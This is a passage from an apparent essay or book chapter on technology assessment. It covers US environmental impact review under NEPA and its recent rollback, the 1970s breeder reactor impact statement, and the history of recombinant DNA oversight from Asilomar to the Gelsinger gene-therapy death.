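The documents have also grown much longer. Bennon and Wilson cite a count of 423 highway statements from the summer of 1971, most of them under 15 pages. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices, although the 1978 rules had set a normal limit of 150 pages. Fear of lawsuits is a likely reason, since an agency can lose in court for leaving something out but hardly ever for including too much.

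People who disagree about the Act quote very different figures for how often it leads to lawsuits. Ruple and Race found that opponents challenged one in 450 decisions in court, while Bennon and Wilson found that opponents sued over 28 percent of major projects. Both figures can be correct because the first is a share of decisions under the Act and the second is a share of major projects.

Ruple and Race counted 1,499 lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2013, or about 115 a year. They divided this yearly average by an estimated 51,000 decisions a year, of which some 48,700 were categorical exclusions. Few people sue over minor decisions such as the repair of a car park, so including them makes the rate very low. The rate is also a rough estimate, because nobody counts the decisions centrally. Ruple and Race also cite an estimate of about 145,000 documents a year, which would make the rate about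 one in 1,260.

Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large energy and transport projects that had completed a full statement between 2010 and 2018, leaving out the exclusions, and checked whether anyone had sued before development. Roughly a quarter of the projects faced a claim under the Act, and 89 percent of the lawsuits included one. Litigation rates were highest in energy, where opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of solar projects, half of pipelines and 38 percent of wind projects.

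| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of all kinds under the Act that opponents challenged, 2001–2013 | about 0.2 percent | Ruple and Race |
| Final statements on whose adequacy a court ruled, 2001–2013 | 16.1 percent | Ruple and Race |
| Final statements that a court held inadequate, 2005–2013 | 6.9 percent | Ruple and Race |
| Large energy and transport projects that opponents took to court, statements from 2010–2018 | 28 percent | Bennon and Wilson |

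The low figure is a fair measure of whether lawsuits are overwhelming the government, but a company planning a solar farm should use the high one.

How much delay these lawsuits cause is less clear. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours changing the law, examined 387 appeals from 2013 to 2022 in *Understanding NEPA Litigation*. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, and an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of the challenged document and the end of the appeal. The institute concludes that the lawsuits mostly cause delay. But cases that reach an appeal take longer than those that don't, and the 4.2 years include any time before the opponents sued. Ruple and Race cite a median of 23 months for lawsuits under the Act.

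A project can sometimes continue while a lawsuit over its environmental review is pending. Ruple and Race counted 128 lawsuits in thirteen years, or about ten a year, in which a judge temporarily stopped a project. Bennon and Wilson, citing the same government survey, report 32 injunctions a year, but they warn that the survey has inconsistencies. Neither figure includes projects that stopped without a court order because a lender wouldn't release money while the permit was in doubt.

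Some critics blame the Act for the high cost of American infrastructure, but Bennon and Wilson conclude that nobody can attribute the rise in costs to a single law. The timing fits the critics' claim, since building costs rose sharply after 1970. One study that Bennon and Wilson describe found that spending per mile of freeway more than tripled in real terms between 1956 and 1993, while the prices of labour and materials barely changed. The study linked the rise to local residents' growing power to demand changes. The Act gave residents some of that power, but so did other laws and the environmental movement.

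### Whether statements changed decisions

The benefits are also hard to measure, because the Act has applied to every federal agency since 1970 and researchers have no exempt agency for comparison. Ruple and Race mention a few studies of its effect on environmental outcomes, but these cover a narrow range of projects in limited areas. The best evidence comes from projects whose designs changed and from how agencies behave.

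The Trans-Alaska Pipeline is probably the best-known case. In 1969 oil companies planned to bury nearly all of an 800-mile pipeline that would carry hot oil. Government geologists warned that the heat would thaw the frozen ground, which could then sink and break the pipe. In April 1970 a federal judge halted the project, partly because the Interior Department had not produced an adequate environmental impact statement. Engineers changed the design during the delay, and more than half of the finished pipeline stands above ground. In 1973 Congress passed a law that cut off most further lawsuits, and construction began.

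Assessment appears to have prevented harm here, but it is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the Act. The geologists would have known about frozen ground without it, and the companies had their own reasons to avoid a broken pipeline. The Act's clearest contribution was to give the engineers more time, since they were still redesigning the pipeline when the companies had hoped to be building it.

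Agencies also change projects to avoid writing a full statement. If an agency adds enough protective measures to bring the expected harm below the "significant" level, it can write a short assessment instead. A road builder might move a bridge away from a spawning ground, which would protect the fish without a full statement. But the same incentive leads some agencies to split one large project into several small ones, which reduces the paperwork but not the harm. Bennon and Wilson report that agencies completed 1,776 statements in 1976 and 577 in 1984. In the 2010s they completed fewer than 170 a year. Better design, wider exclusions and fewer large projects could all have contributed to the fall.

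Agencies usually carry out the protective measures they promise in a statement. Forecasts about these measures were the most accurate kind in Culhane's audit for Environment Canada, with 22 of 35 rated close. When the Corps of Engineers blasted rock near oil tanks in Massachusetts, it promised to keep vibration at the nearest building on shore below 0.5 inches per second. The contractor measured about the same vibration, 0.52, from a small child jumping on a carpeted floor. Nearly all the readings from the blasting were under half the promised limit.

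Other changes had less to do with the environment. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a highway underground, signed more than 1,500 agreements so that opponents would not sue, and these made up half the project's cost. Elsewhere, some groups have threatened to sue to win concessions unrelated to any damage. In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental impact when deciding whether a project needed a full statement.

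Bennon and Wilson are critical of the Act but think it has probably been a net benefit to the American environment, because officials who have to study harm will sometimes avoid it. That seems a reasonable inference. There is good evidence that the Act changed projects, but no one has measured how much harm those changes prevented or whether preventing it was worth the cost.

### The retreat since 2023

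Congress began to cut back the procedure in 2023, when it wrote deadlines and page limits into the Act. Agencies now have two years to complete a statement, which normally can't exceed 150 pages, not counting appendices. The amendments did not require anyone to check whether forecasts came true.

The larger change came in May 2025, when the Supreme Court decided the case of the Utah railway, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A lower court had rejected the Board's 3,600-page statement because it did not fully analyse the effects of drilling more oil in Utah and refining it on the Gulf Coast. All eight justices who took part sided with the Board. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to agencies about how much detail a statement needs. He called the Act "a procedural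 cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The other three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to refuse a railway over what other people would do with the oil.

Supporters of the ruling argue that judges had turned a duty to study harm into a means of blocking projects, and that agencies had responded by writing ever longer documents. They add that a railway regulator knows little about refineries and can't control them. Critics reply that the railway's main purpose was to carry oil, so a study that excludes the oil misses most of what the railway would do. Other agencies may study each well or refinery separately, but perhaps nobody will add up the effects.

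The ruling also gives agencies that assess a general-purpose technology strong legal grounds for leaving out the effects of what other people build with it. The Act can still require a statement on a whole programme, as it did for the breeder reactor, but only if a federal agency runs the programme.

Meanwhile the Trump administration was removing the government-wide rules. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued them, relying on a 1977 order by President Carter for its power to bind other agencies. In November 2024 a federal appeals panel wrote that the council had never had that power. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025, and the council withdrew the rules that April and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. The Act still applies, but each agency now follows its own procedures, and several no longer have to publish a draft for comment.

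The administration argued that the rules were unlawful and had slowed construction. Environmental groups objected that common rules had let companies and the public know what to expect from any agency, and that comments have little effect once an agency has finished its statement. The rules had already been unstable, because the first Trump administration revised them in 2020 and the Biden administration then reversed parts of that revision.

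Congress then went further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which sets new limits on lawsuits and on the scope and length of reviews under NEPA (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). It also makes permits harder to revoke. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 in November 2026, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December (KBFT, *U.S. House of Representatives vote on Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026). President Trump signed it two days later. Opponents of an energy project now have 150 days to sue instead of years (Inquisitr, *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects*, 2026).

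The bill's supporters included oil and gas companies, manufacturers, trade unions and renewable energy developers, who wanted a faster and more predictable process. Renewable energy developers had particular reasons to support it, because solar projects had faced the most lawsuits in Bennon and Wilson's data, and the Trump administration had been obstructing renewable energy, which made secure permits valuable. Many environmental groups and several tribal groups opposed the bill because they thought it would weaken protection for the environment and tribes' rights.

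Ruple and Race found that agencies that spent less time on their statements tended to face more lawsuits, so faster reviews could lead to more time in court than they save. But the pattern rests on only eight agencies and could easily be due to chance, and a shorter deadline for suing may change how opponents behave.

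## The breeder reactor programme: one impact statement for a whole technology

Federal agencies usually write an impact statement for a proposed project at a particular site. In June 1973 the D.C. Circuit ordered the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, to write one for a technology still in development, the liquid metal fast breeder reactor (*Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, 1973).

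### Why the Commission wanted breeders

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, whose atoms split readily enough to run an ordinary reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly goes to waste. A breeder turns uranium-238 into fuel. A blanket of it surrounds the core, and some of the neutrons (the particles that split atoms) escape the core and convert blanket atoms into plutonium-239, which reactors can burn. Molten sodium, a liquid metal, carries off the heat. The reactor has no water to slow the neutrons down, so they stay fast. The D.C. Circuit used an estimate that a typical breeder would make enough plutonium in about ten years to refuel itself and fuel another reactor of similar size.

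The Commission expected electricity demand to keep growing fast and supplies of cheap uranium to run short. Ordinary reactors use only 1 or 2 percent of the energy in their uranium, according to GAO's *U.S. Fast Breeder Reactor Program Needs Direction* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors. With breeders, the 280,000 tons of leftover uranium at American enrichment plants could in theory have supplied all the country's electricity for several centuries.

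In 1967 the Commission made this reactor its first priority, ahead of three rival breeder designs. In 1971 President Nixon set 1980 as the target for finishing a demonstration plant, which the government later planned to build on the Clinch River in Tennessee. In 1969 the Commission had estimated how many breeders utilities would build if a viable industry existed by the mid-1980s: 49 in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s, 733 in the 2000s and 1,369 in the 2010s, according to a 1974 law-journal note, *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs*.

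### Too early to assess, or too late

The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that explained scientific questions to the public, sued the Commission in 1971. The Commission agreed that each test reactor and demonstration plant needed its own impact statement, and it had already written two. But it would not write one for the whole programme. Its chairman, James Schlesinger, told a Senate hearing that statements were meant for "the particular facility or a particular project". Its lawyers added that nobody could yet say anything useful about the programme as a whole.

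The trial judge accepted this. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission*, Hart (1972) reasoned that the breeder was still a research project, that nobody could be certain it would ever pay, and that nothing done so far had significantly affected the environment. An impact statement would be due when the government built a demonstration plant.

The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the decision. Judge Skelly Wright, who wrote the opinion, found the crystal-ball objection hard to take seriously because the Commission had already forecast the programme's costs and benefits beyond the year 2000. It had used those forecasts, which left out the environment, to ask Congress for money. The court thought that environmental forecasts of the same quality would be enough. Some of the figures already existed, including the Commission's own estimate of 600,000 cubic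 feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000.

Wright also argued that by the time technologies are ready to sell, "the investment in their development acts to compel their application". The programme was spending more than $100 million a year, and the Commission admitted that this had slowed work on other energy technologies. If the Commission waited until the breeder was ready before assessing it, there would be little left to decide. David Collingridge's account of entrenchment, seven years later, describes the same problem.

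The court still had to say how early is early enough. Its test, which the Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) sets out, consists of four questions to be weighed together:

- How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
- How much meaningful information is there about its effects, and about the alternatives and theirs?
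- How far is the programme making commitments that nobody can reverse, and closing off other options?
- How severe will the environmental effects be if the technology succeeds?

For the breeder, the court thought all four answers called for a statement immediately. It did not expect precision, and the Commission could describe what it knew, point out what it didn't, and amend the statement later. The court also suggested that agencies running long research programmes regularly ask whether a statement was due, and required them to give written reasons if they decided against one.

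The test is sensible, but the answer to its first question depends heavily on how optimistic the agency is. The Commission had promised Congress hundreds of breeders, so it could hardly tell the judges that breeders were a remote possibility. A more candid agency with more doubts about the same reactor might have put off its statement for years. The trial judge's doubts about whether breeders would ever be profitable turned out to be better founded than the Commission's forecasts.

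### What the statement covered

The Commission issued a draft in March 1974 and a proposed final version in January 1975, the month the Energy Research and Development Administration took over its research. The new agency published the final statement that December. *Final environmental statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program. Volume 3* contains 34 letters of comment and the agency's replies.

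The statement dealt with reactor accidents, plutonium theft, health effects, radioactive waste, other energy sources, and the programme's costs and benefits. It also forecast electricity demand up to 2020. No statement on a single plant could have covered these subjects properly. One breeder produces a manageable amount of plutonium, but the Commission's plans implied more than 30,000 tons by 2020, and a softball-sized piece is enough for a bomb.

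That comparison comes from *Bypassing the Breeder* (Cochran, Speth and Tamplin, 1975), a critique from the Natural Resources Defense Council. Gustave Speth had argued the institute's case in court. The critique also raised concerns about accidents. Losing some cooling water slows the chain reaction in an ordinary reactor, but losing sodium from a breeder's core can speed it up. The concern was not entirely theoretical, because Fermi-1, an early commercial breeder in Michigan, had suffered a partial meltdown.

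In June 1975 Robert Seamans, the head of the new agency, found that the proposed statement amply justified continuing the research, but that serious problems with safety, safeguards against theft, health effects and waste were unresolved. GAO later reported that the agency revised its programme in 1976 in response to the statement's findings. The agency would settle the outstanding environmental, technical and economic questions, then decide by 1986 whether to commercialise the breeder.

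The statement's clearest effect was a change in the breeder plan. The Commission's 1968 plan had aimed for "maximum development and use" of a breeder industry, while the revised plan allowed for a decision against one. The agency still meant to build the demonstration plants and to have industry ready in case it decided to go ahead.

### The forecasts of demand

The weakest part of the statement was the case for needing breeders. The Environmental Protection Agency had judged the draft inadequate, largely because of its cost-benefit analysis. Cochran and colleagues then reworked the analysis using the Commission's own method and identified seven assumptions that favoured the breeder. The most important concerned the extra cost of building one, the supply of uranium and growth in electricity demand. When they used figures from outside experts, they found that every $10 spent on developing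 the breeder would return $1 or less in cheaper energy, and that breeders would not compete with ordinary reactors until after 2010.

They also noticed that the introduction to the proposed final statement gave a lower forecast of demand and a later starting date than the cost-benefit analysis used. Putting those two figures into the analysis, and changing nothing else, reduced the programme's net benefit to zero.

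The critics' forecasts were not very good either. They wrote that projections like the Commission's could imply electricity use in 2020 more than fifteen times that of 1975, and they thought it conservative to assume no more than half the Commission's figure. Consumption roughly doubled, so even the critics' upper limit was far too high. They cited estimates that by 2020 solar power could supply 20 percent of the Commission's projected demand, geothermal 6 percent and fusion about 8 percent. Solar actually supplied about 3 percent of a much smaller total, geothermal less than half a percent and fusion nothing. But their main conclusion, that the country could wait for the breeder at no cost, still held despite these errors because demand grew so slowly.

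The Commission's figures implied 502 new breeders by 2000. American utilities built none of them, so nobody can check the statement's forecasts about accidents, stolen plutonium or waste. The only forecasts anyone can check are those about demand for the technology, which are easy to overlook in an environmental document.

### The end of Clinch River

In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial breeders indefinitely and proposed to cancel the Clinch River plant. His administration feared that a trade in plutonium fuel would help other countries build nuclear weapons. It also expected slower growth in demand and more plentiful uranium, and it considered the plant too small, too expensive and out of date.

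Carter's energy adviser, James Schlesinger, had defended the Commission's refusal to assess the programme. In the 1977 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Carter*, he reported on a review by a committee of the breeder's supporters and opponents, including Thomas Cochran. He showed that the need for breeders depended on two uncertain numbers, the size of the uranium supply and the growth in demand. If the country had 1.8 million tons of uranium, it needed the existing programme. If it had 3.7 million tons and demand grew by 3.3 percent a year after 2000, breeders would come into use shortly after the turn of the century, but with growth of 1.5 percent they could wait until about 2010. He advised Carter to defer construction but finish the design, and did not mention the impact statement.

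Congress kept funding the plant, and GAO sided with Congress against most of Carter's reasoning. It pointed out that all the plutonium in existing weapons had come from research or military reactors, that Britain, France and the Soviet Union were going ahead with breeders anyway, and that uranium estimates were uncertain enough to justify almost any date for introducing breeders. The auditors were right about the uncertainty, but it weakened the case for building breeders soon as well as the case for waiting, and the uranium shortage they wanted to insure against did not come.

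President Reagan revived the project on 8 October 1981. Less than four weeks later the Department of Energy, which had inherited the programme, announced that it would update the impact statement. The order of events suggests that the update had little chance of changing the decision. The department's *Final Environmental Impact Statement, Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor Program* (1982) raised the 1975 estimate of American uranium resources by about 50 percent, which weakened the original case for breeders. Officials still urged rapid progress because they thought a shortage of electricity would be worse than having the breeder ready before it could compete.

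They also left out any new cost-benefit analysis. They explained that the rules did not require one, and that the future price of coal, the growth of nuclear power and other inputs were too uncertain for the result to mean much. That may well have been true, but the Commission had used such an analysis to promote the programme despite the same uncertainty.

Meanwhile the plant's estimated cost kept rising from the original $700 million. According to GAO, it had passed $1.7 billion by 1975 and reached about $2.6 billion by 1979. By 1983 it was about $4 billion. Conservatives who did not object to nuclear power joined environmentalists in opposing the plant. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) noted that the Commission had once expected 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, and that the government now expected 105. In October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further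 funding, which ended the project.

The impact statement probably did less to bring this about than cost and falling forecasts of demand. Utilities were cancelling orders for ordinary reactors in the mid-1970s, which would have shown the Commission's figures to be wrong even if it had never published them. Fear of proliferation mattered a great deal to Carter, but it did not persuade Congress, and Reagan set it aside. Experience abroad points the same way, although Russia kept building breeders. Britain shut its prototype breeder in 1994, France closed its full-size one in the late 1990s, and West Germany finished one but never switched it on. None of the three had the American Act, though Britain and West Germany held inquiries of their own.

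Still, the statement made the Commission's assumptions public, so opponents could recalculate them, and one of those opponents was on the committee that advised the White House two years later. It also led the agency to treat commercialisation as a separate decision. It may have made the programme easier to cancel, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive.

### How the duty shrank

The Supreme Court rejected the timing test three years later, in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Environmental groups wanted a statement on coal mining across the Northern Great Plains, and the appeals court had used the four questions to decide whether one was due. The Supreme Court held that the Act requires a statement when an agency makes a proposal, and that judges may not pick an earlier moment by weighing factors of their own. The Interior Department had proposed individual mines and leases but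 no plan for the region, so it did not have to write a regional statement. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in part, would have let courts intervene earlier, while a statement could still influence the plans.

The D.C. Circuit had also relied on treating the Commission's annual budget request as a proposal for legislation, which requires an impact statement under the Act. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979), holding that funding requests are not proposals for legislation.

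Agencies may still have to prepare a statement on a programme they have proposed, or on several connected proposals. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 rules kept the principle from the breeder case, requiring agencies to finish statements on new technologies before investment in a programme was likely to restrict later alternatives. That requirement lapsed no later than 2025, when the council withdrew its rules.

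Courts have seldom enforced it. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987), campaigners asked for an impact statement on the Agriculture Department's research into more productive farm animals. The D.C. Circuit refused because it saw the research as separate projects rather than a single programme like the breeder. An agency that spreads its research widely, or never writes down an overall plan, is therefore less likely to owe a statement than one that plans carefully.

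No official count of impact statements on technology programmes seems to exist, but the known examples are few, and agencies produced most of them without a court order. Regulators wrote one on plutonium fuel for ordinary reactors in 1976, NASA on the space shuttle in 1978, and the Department of Energy on cleaner ways of burning coal in 1989. The Pentagon assessed its biological defence research the same year, after settling a lawsuit. In 2008 the Department of Energy drafted a statement on a new generation of nuclear fuel technologies, including fast reactors, but cancelled it the following year after a new administration dropped the plan to deploy the technologies.

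## Recombinant DNA: from a voluntary pause to review of experiments

A lawsuit forced the Atomic Energy Commission to assess its breeder programme. In July 1974, a year after the ruling, eleven American biologists asked for an assessment of their own field and offered to stop some of their experiments in the meantime.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. Bernard Talbot, an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, explains the method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids, separate from their chromosome. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut both the plasmids and DNA from another organism, such as a frog, then mixes the two. Some plasmids close up again with a piece of frog DNA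 inside. The researcher puts these plasmids back into bacteria, where they multiply whenever the cells divide, soon producing millions of copies of the frog DNA. The foreign piece is usually one gene or less, added to thousands of the bacterium's own.

### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

The usual host for recombinant DNA was *Escherichia coli*, a human gut bacterium. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to move DNA from an animal tumour virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*. A cancer researcher who heard about the plan "had a fit", according to Pendorf (1985), in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*. If the new virus escaped, it might survive in people's gut bacteria and expose those people to DNA that causes tumours. Berg postponed the experiment.

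Others at a 1973 conference had similar worries and wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to chair a committee. Its open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee also asked NIH to have the hazards tested and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the plasmid method, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

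Nobody could enforce the pause, but researchers seem to have kept to it. In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) gave ignorance as the reason for caution. It said precautions should be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more. Some experiments, such as cloning the genes for toxins, looked too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

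### Matching containment to risk

The main idea to come out of Asilomar was that the barriers around an experiment should match its estimated risk. Physical barriers include safety cabinets and airlocks. Biological barriers are bacteria and plasmids weakened so that they can hardly survive outside the laboratory. With both in place, an escape would matter only if both failed.

NIH issued detailed rules in June 1976. The final version was stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels of physical containment. P1 required ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 required air to flow into the laboratory, not out of it. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked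 through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets.

There were also three levels of biological containment. EK1 required K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human bowel, and an approved plasmid or virus to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the system further and show that no more than one in 100 million of the bacteria could preserve the inserted DNA outside special laboratory conditions. A spill of a billion bacteria would then leave no more than about ten survivors carrying it. EK3 required the same result in tests on animals or people.

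The Asilomar participants thought that the DNA of warm-blooded animals was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. For experiments that cut up all of a mouse's DNA and cloned the unidentified fragments, they therefore called for a "moderate risk" laboratory and a weakened host, which became P3 and EK2 in the NIH rules. Random fragments of frog DNA needed only a "low risk" laboratory and the safest host available. Once a biologist had purified a mouse gene and shown that it was harmless, work on that gene could move to a low-risk laboratory too.

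The rules required experiments with random fragments of monkey or human DNA to use either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 host for approval, so in practice these experiments needed a P4 laboratory, and only a few existed.

All of these levels were guesses about hazards nobody had measured, but they were explicit, so researchers could challenge a particular one with evidence.

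### How the committee worked

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which wrote the guidelines for NIH, first met the day after Asilomar ended. Researchers looked up the containment their experiments required, and a biosafety committee at their university checked that the laboratory met it. The national committee revised the rules, judged the evidence for weakened hosts and considered exceptions, but it did not review every experiment.

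From December 1978 anyone could propose a change to the rules. NIH published the proposal at least thirty days before a meeting, and the committee discussed it and any comments in public, then voted. An NIH official then made the decision and published it. The committee began with 14 members, all scientists. NIH added two laymen in 1976 and enlarged it to 25 members in 1978, at least six of whom knew about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

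NIH could stop recombinant DNA work at a university by withholding funding, which gave the committee more power than the Office of Technology Assessment had. Private companies were outside this system. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have covered industry, but none reached the floor of either house. Many companies followed the rules anyway, and 51 had registered their own biosafety committees with NIH by 1983. Pendorf suggests they wanted some protection from lawsuits and hoped to discourage towns from passing stricter laws.

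### Testing the risks and relaxing the rules

The Asilomar participants had admitted that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in the wild or cause infections. In June 1977 specialists in those subjects joined a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. According to Talbot, the experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Researchers had already tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from the bacterium that causes dysentery. The historian Susan Wright later argued that public accounts exaggerated the agreement. In her view, the experts mainly agreed that K-12 would not start an epidemic, which did not settle whether it could make a laboratory worker ill.

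The best-known experiment tested the second type of work that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH led a team that put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. The team gave mice the live bacteria by mouth and by injection, and reported in 1979 that those given bacteria with the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected. Certain purified forms of the recombined DNA did infect some mice when injected, but far less readily than the virus itself. Critics thought these infections deserved more attention than they got.

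NIH had begun to relax the rules by then. The December 1978 revision lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. Further changes followed about every three months. In 1980 NIH moved most work with K-12 to P1, and in 1981 it exempted most of that work. Within about five years, the biologist with the mouse DNA could work at an ordinary bench instead of in a specially ventilated laboratory.

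NIH relaxed its guidelines before it had all the evidence, so the early changes depended heavily on expert judgement. It first proposed a formal programme of risk assessment in April 1979, four months after the main relaxation and almost five years after Berg's committee had asked for experiments on the hazards.

### Whether the fear was a false alarm

Relaxing the rules also provided the comparison missing from the story of the refrigerator seals. If strict containment had been preventing an epidemic, signs of harm should have appeared once thousands of laboratories stopped using it. Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant clones and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Nobody has demonstrated one in four more decades of routine cloning. For ordinary work with K-12, the feared cancer epidemic was a false alarm, although the scientists who raised it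 had described it only as a possibility.

Watson soon regretted signing the letter, and the precautions hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take the work to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. Scientists working with Genentech succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, a method the rules treated more leniently.

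A pause was still sensible in 1974. It delayed some experiments by seven months, whereas nobody could have recalled a harmful organism from people's intestines. The rules that followed were also easy to correct, as David Collingridge would recommend a few years later. The choice of people to consult was weaker. Specialists in gut bacteria could have explained much earlier how poorly K-12 survives in people, which might have avoided several years of work under P3 and P4 containment.

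By 1981 safety was no longer the only reason to keep the rules. When the committee proposed making them voluntary that year, some scientists objected that the public wasn't ready or that towns might respond with stricter rules. NIH kept them mandatory for the institutions it funded.

### The first field release

The 1976 rules banned the deliberate release of engineered organisms. The 1978 revision allowed exceptions, and Steven Lindow and a colleague at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for one. Certain bacteria on leaves make a protein that helps ice crystals form. Lindow removed the gene for this protein from some of the bacteria and wanted to spray them on potato plants to crowd out the natural ones and protect the crop from light frosts.

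The committee deferred Lindow's first application because of environmental questions and unanimously recommended a revised one, which NIH approved in 1983. Three environmental groups, including the Foundation on Economic Trends, then sued, arguing that NIH had ignored the National Environmental Policy Act. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), a district court in Washington noted that no one disputed that NIH had approved the experiment without an environmental impact statement or even the shorter assessment. The court halted the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other release.

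Opponents found some of their best arguments in Lindow's own papers. Lindow had suggested that the natural bacteria might kill insects in a frost, help hardy plants freeze slowly enough to survive, and contribute to rainfall. The university and NIH replied that the altered bacteria had not outcompeted natural ones in laboratory chambers. Pendorf thought the experiment was probably harmless, but pointed out that even if the bacteria never spread by themselves, farmers could spread them over a whole region.

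The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on Lindow's experiment but lifted the ban on approving others (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985). It also suggested that NIH consider an impact statement on releases in general. Judge Skelly Wright, who had written the breeder opinion twelve years earlier, again wrote for the court. *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria* (Kimball, 1985) reports that NIH's only written discussion of whether the bacteria might spread was one sentence in the committee's minutes, which stated that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival.

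The ruling showed that outsiders couldn't tell how the committee had reached its judgement, but it did not establish that the judgement was wrong. The committee had spent years working out how to keep organisms inside laboratories, and that experience was of little use for assessing an experiment designed to release them.

In April 1987 Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed similar bacteria on strawberries in California, and Lindow treated potatoes soon afterwards. The crops suffered less frost damage, and nobody reported harm to the surroundings. But no company ever sold the product, so the fears about insects and rainfall, which concerned large-scale use, remain untested. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Advanced Genetic Sciences for having earlier tested the bacteria on trees on its roof without permission.

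Environmental releases of engineered microbes are still hard to assess. GAO's *Biotechnology* (2026) finds that nobody fully understands the benefits and risks of using these microbes to clean up waste, and that regulations make the microbes difficult to test. Genetic barriers may help, but most are designed for confined settings, as Kim and Mueth (2026) note in *Genetic Biocontainment of Engineered Microbes for Environmental Release*.

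### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

By the 1990s much of the committee's work concerned gene therapy, in which doctors put a working gene into a patient's cells. In December 1995 it reviewed a University of Pennsylvania trial for people who lack a liver enzyme that helps clear ammonia from the blood. Babies with the severe form often die soon after birth. The researchers wanted to test the treatment's safety in adults with a mild form, partly because they feared parents of a dying baby would feel unable to refuse.

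The researchers planned to use a disabled cold virus to carry the gene into the liver through an artery. Some reviewers thought this too dangerous for people who were fairly well and could expect no benefit. The committee approved the trial after the researchers agreed to inject the virus into a vein instead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also had to approve the trial, later had the researchers switch back to the artery, and nobody told the committee.

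Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona who controlled the disease with diet and drugs, received the virus on 13 September 1999. It set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later.

FDA investigators found that earlier volunteers had shown signs of liver damage serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and consulted the agency. The researchers had not reported these signs promptly, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. The university disputed some of the findings. In 2005 it paid about $517,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

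Researchers outside Pennsylvania had also failed to report serious adverse events. When NIH asked those using the same type of virus for their records, it learned of 691 such events. The researchers had reported only 39 of them to NIH promptly, as its rules required, although the FDA had received reports of many of the others.

The committee had therefore recognised a danger in advance, though it did not predict the exact reaction that killed Gelsinger. It reviewed the plan once and was not told about later changes to the plan or about injured patients, so it could do little to protect the next volunteer. It was also losing authority while the trial was under way. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed abolishing the committee, and although it survived until 2019, NIH ended its role in approving trials in 1997.

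### What the scientists left out

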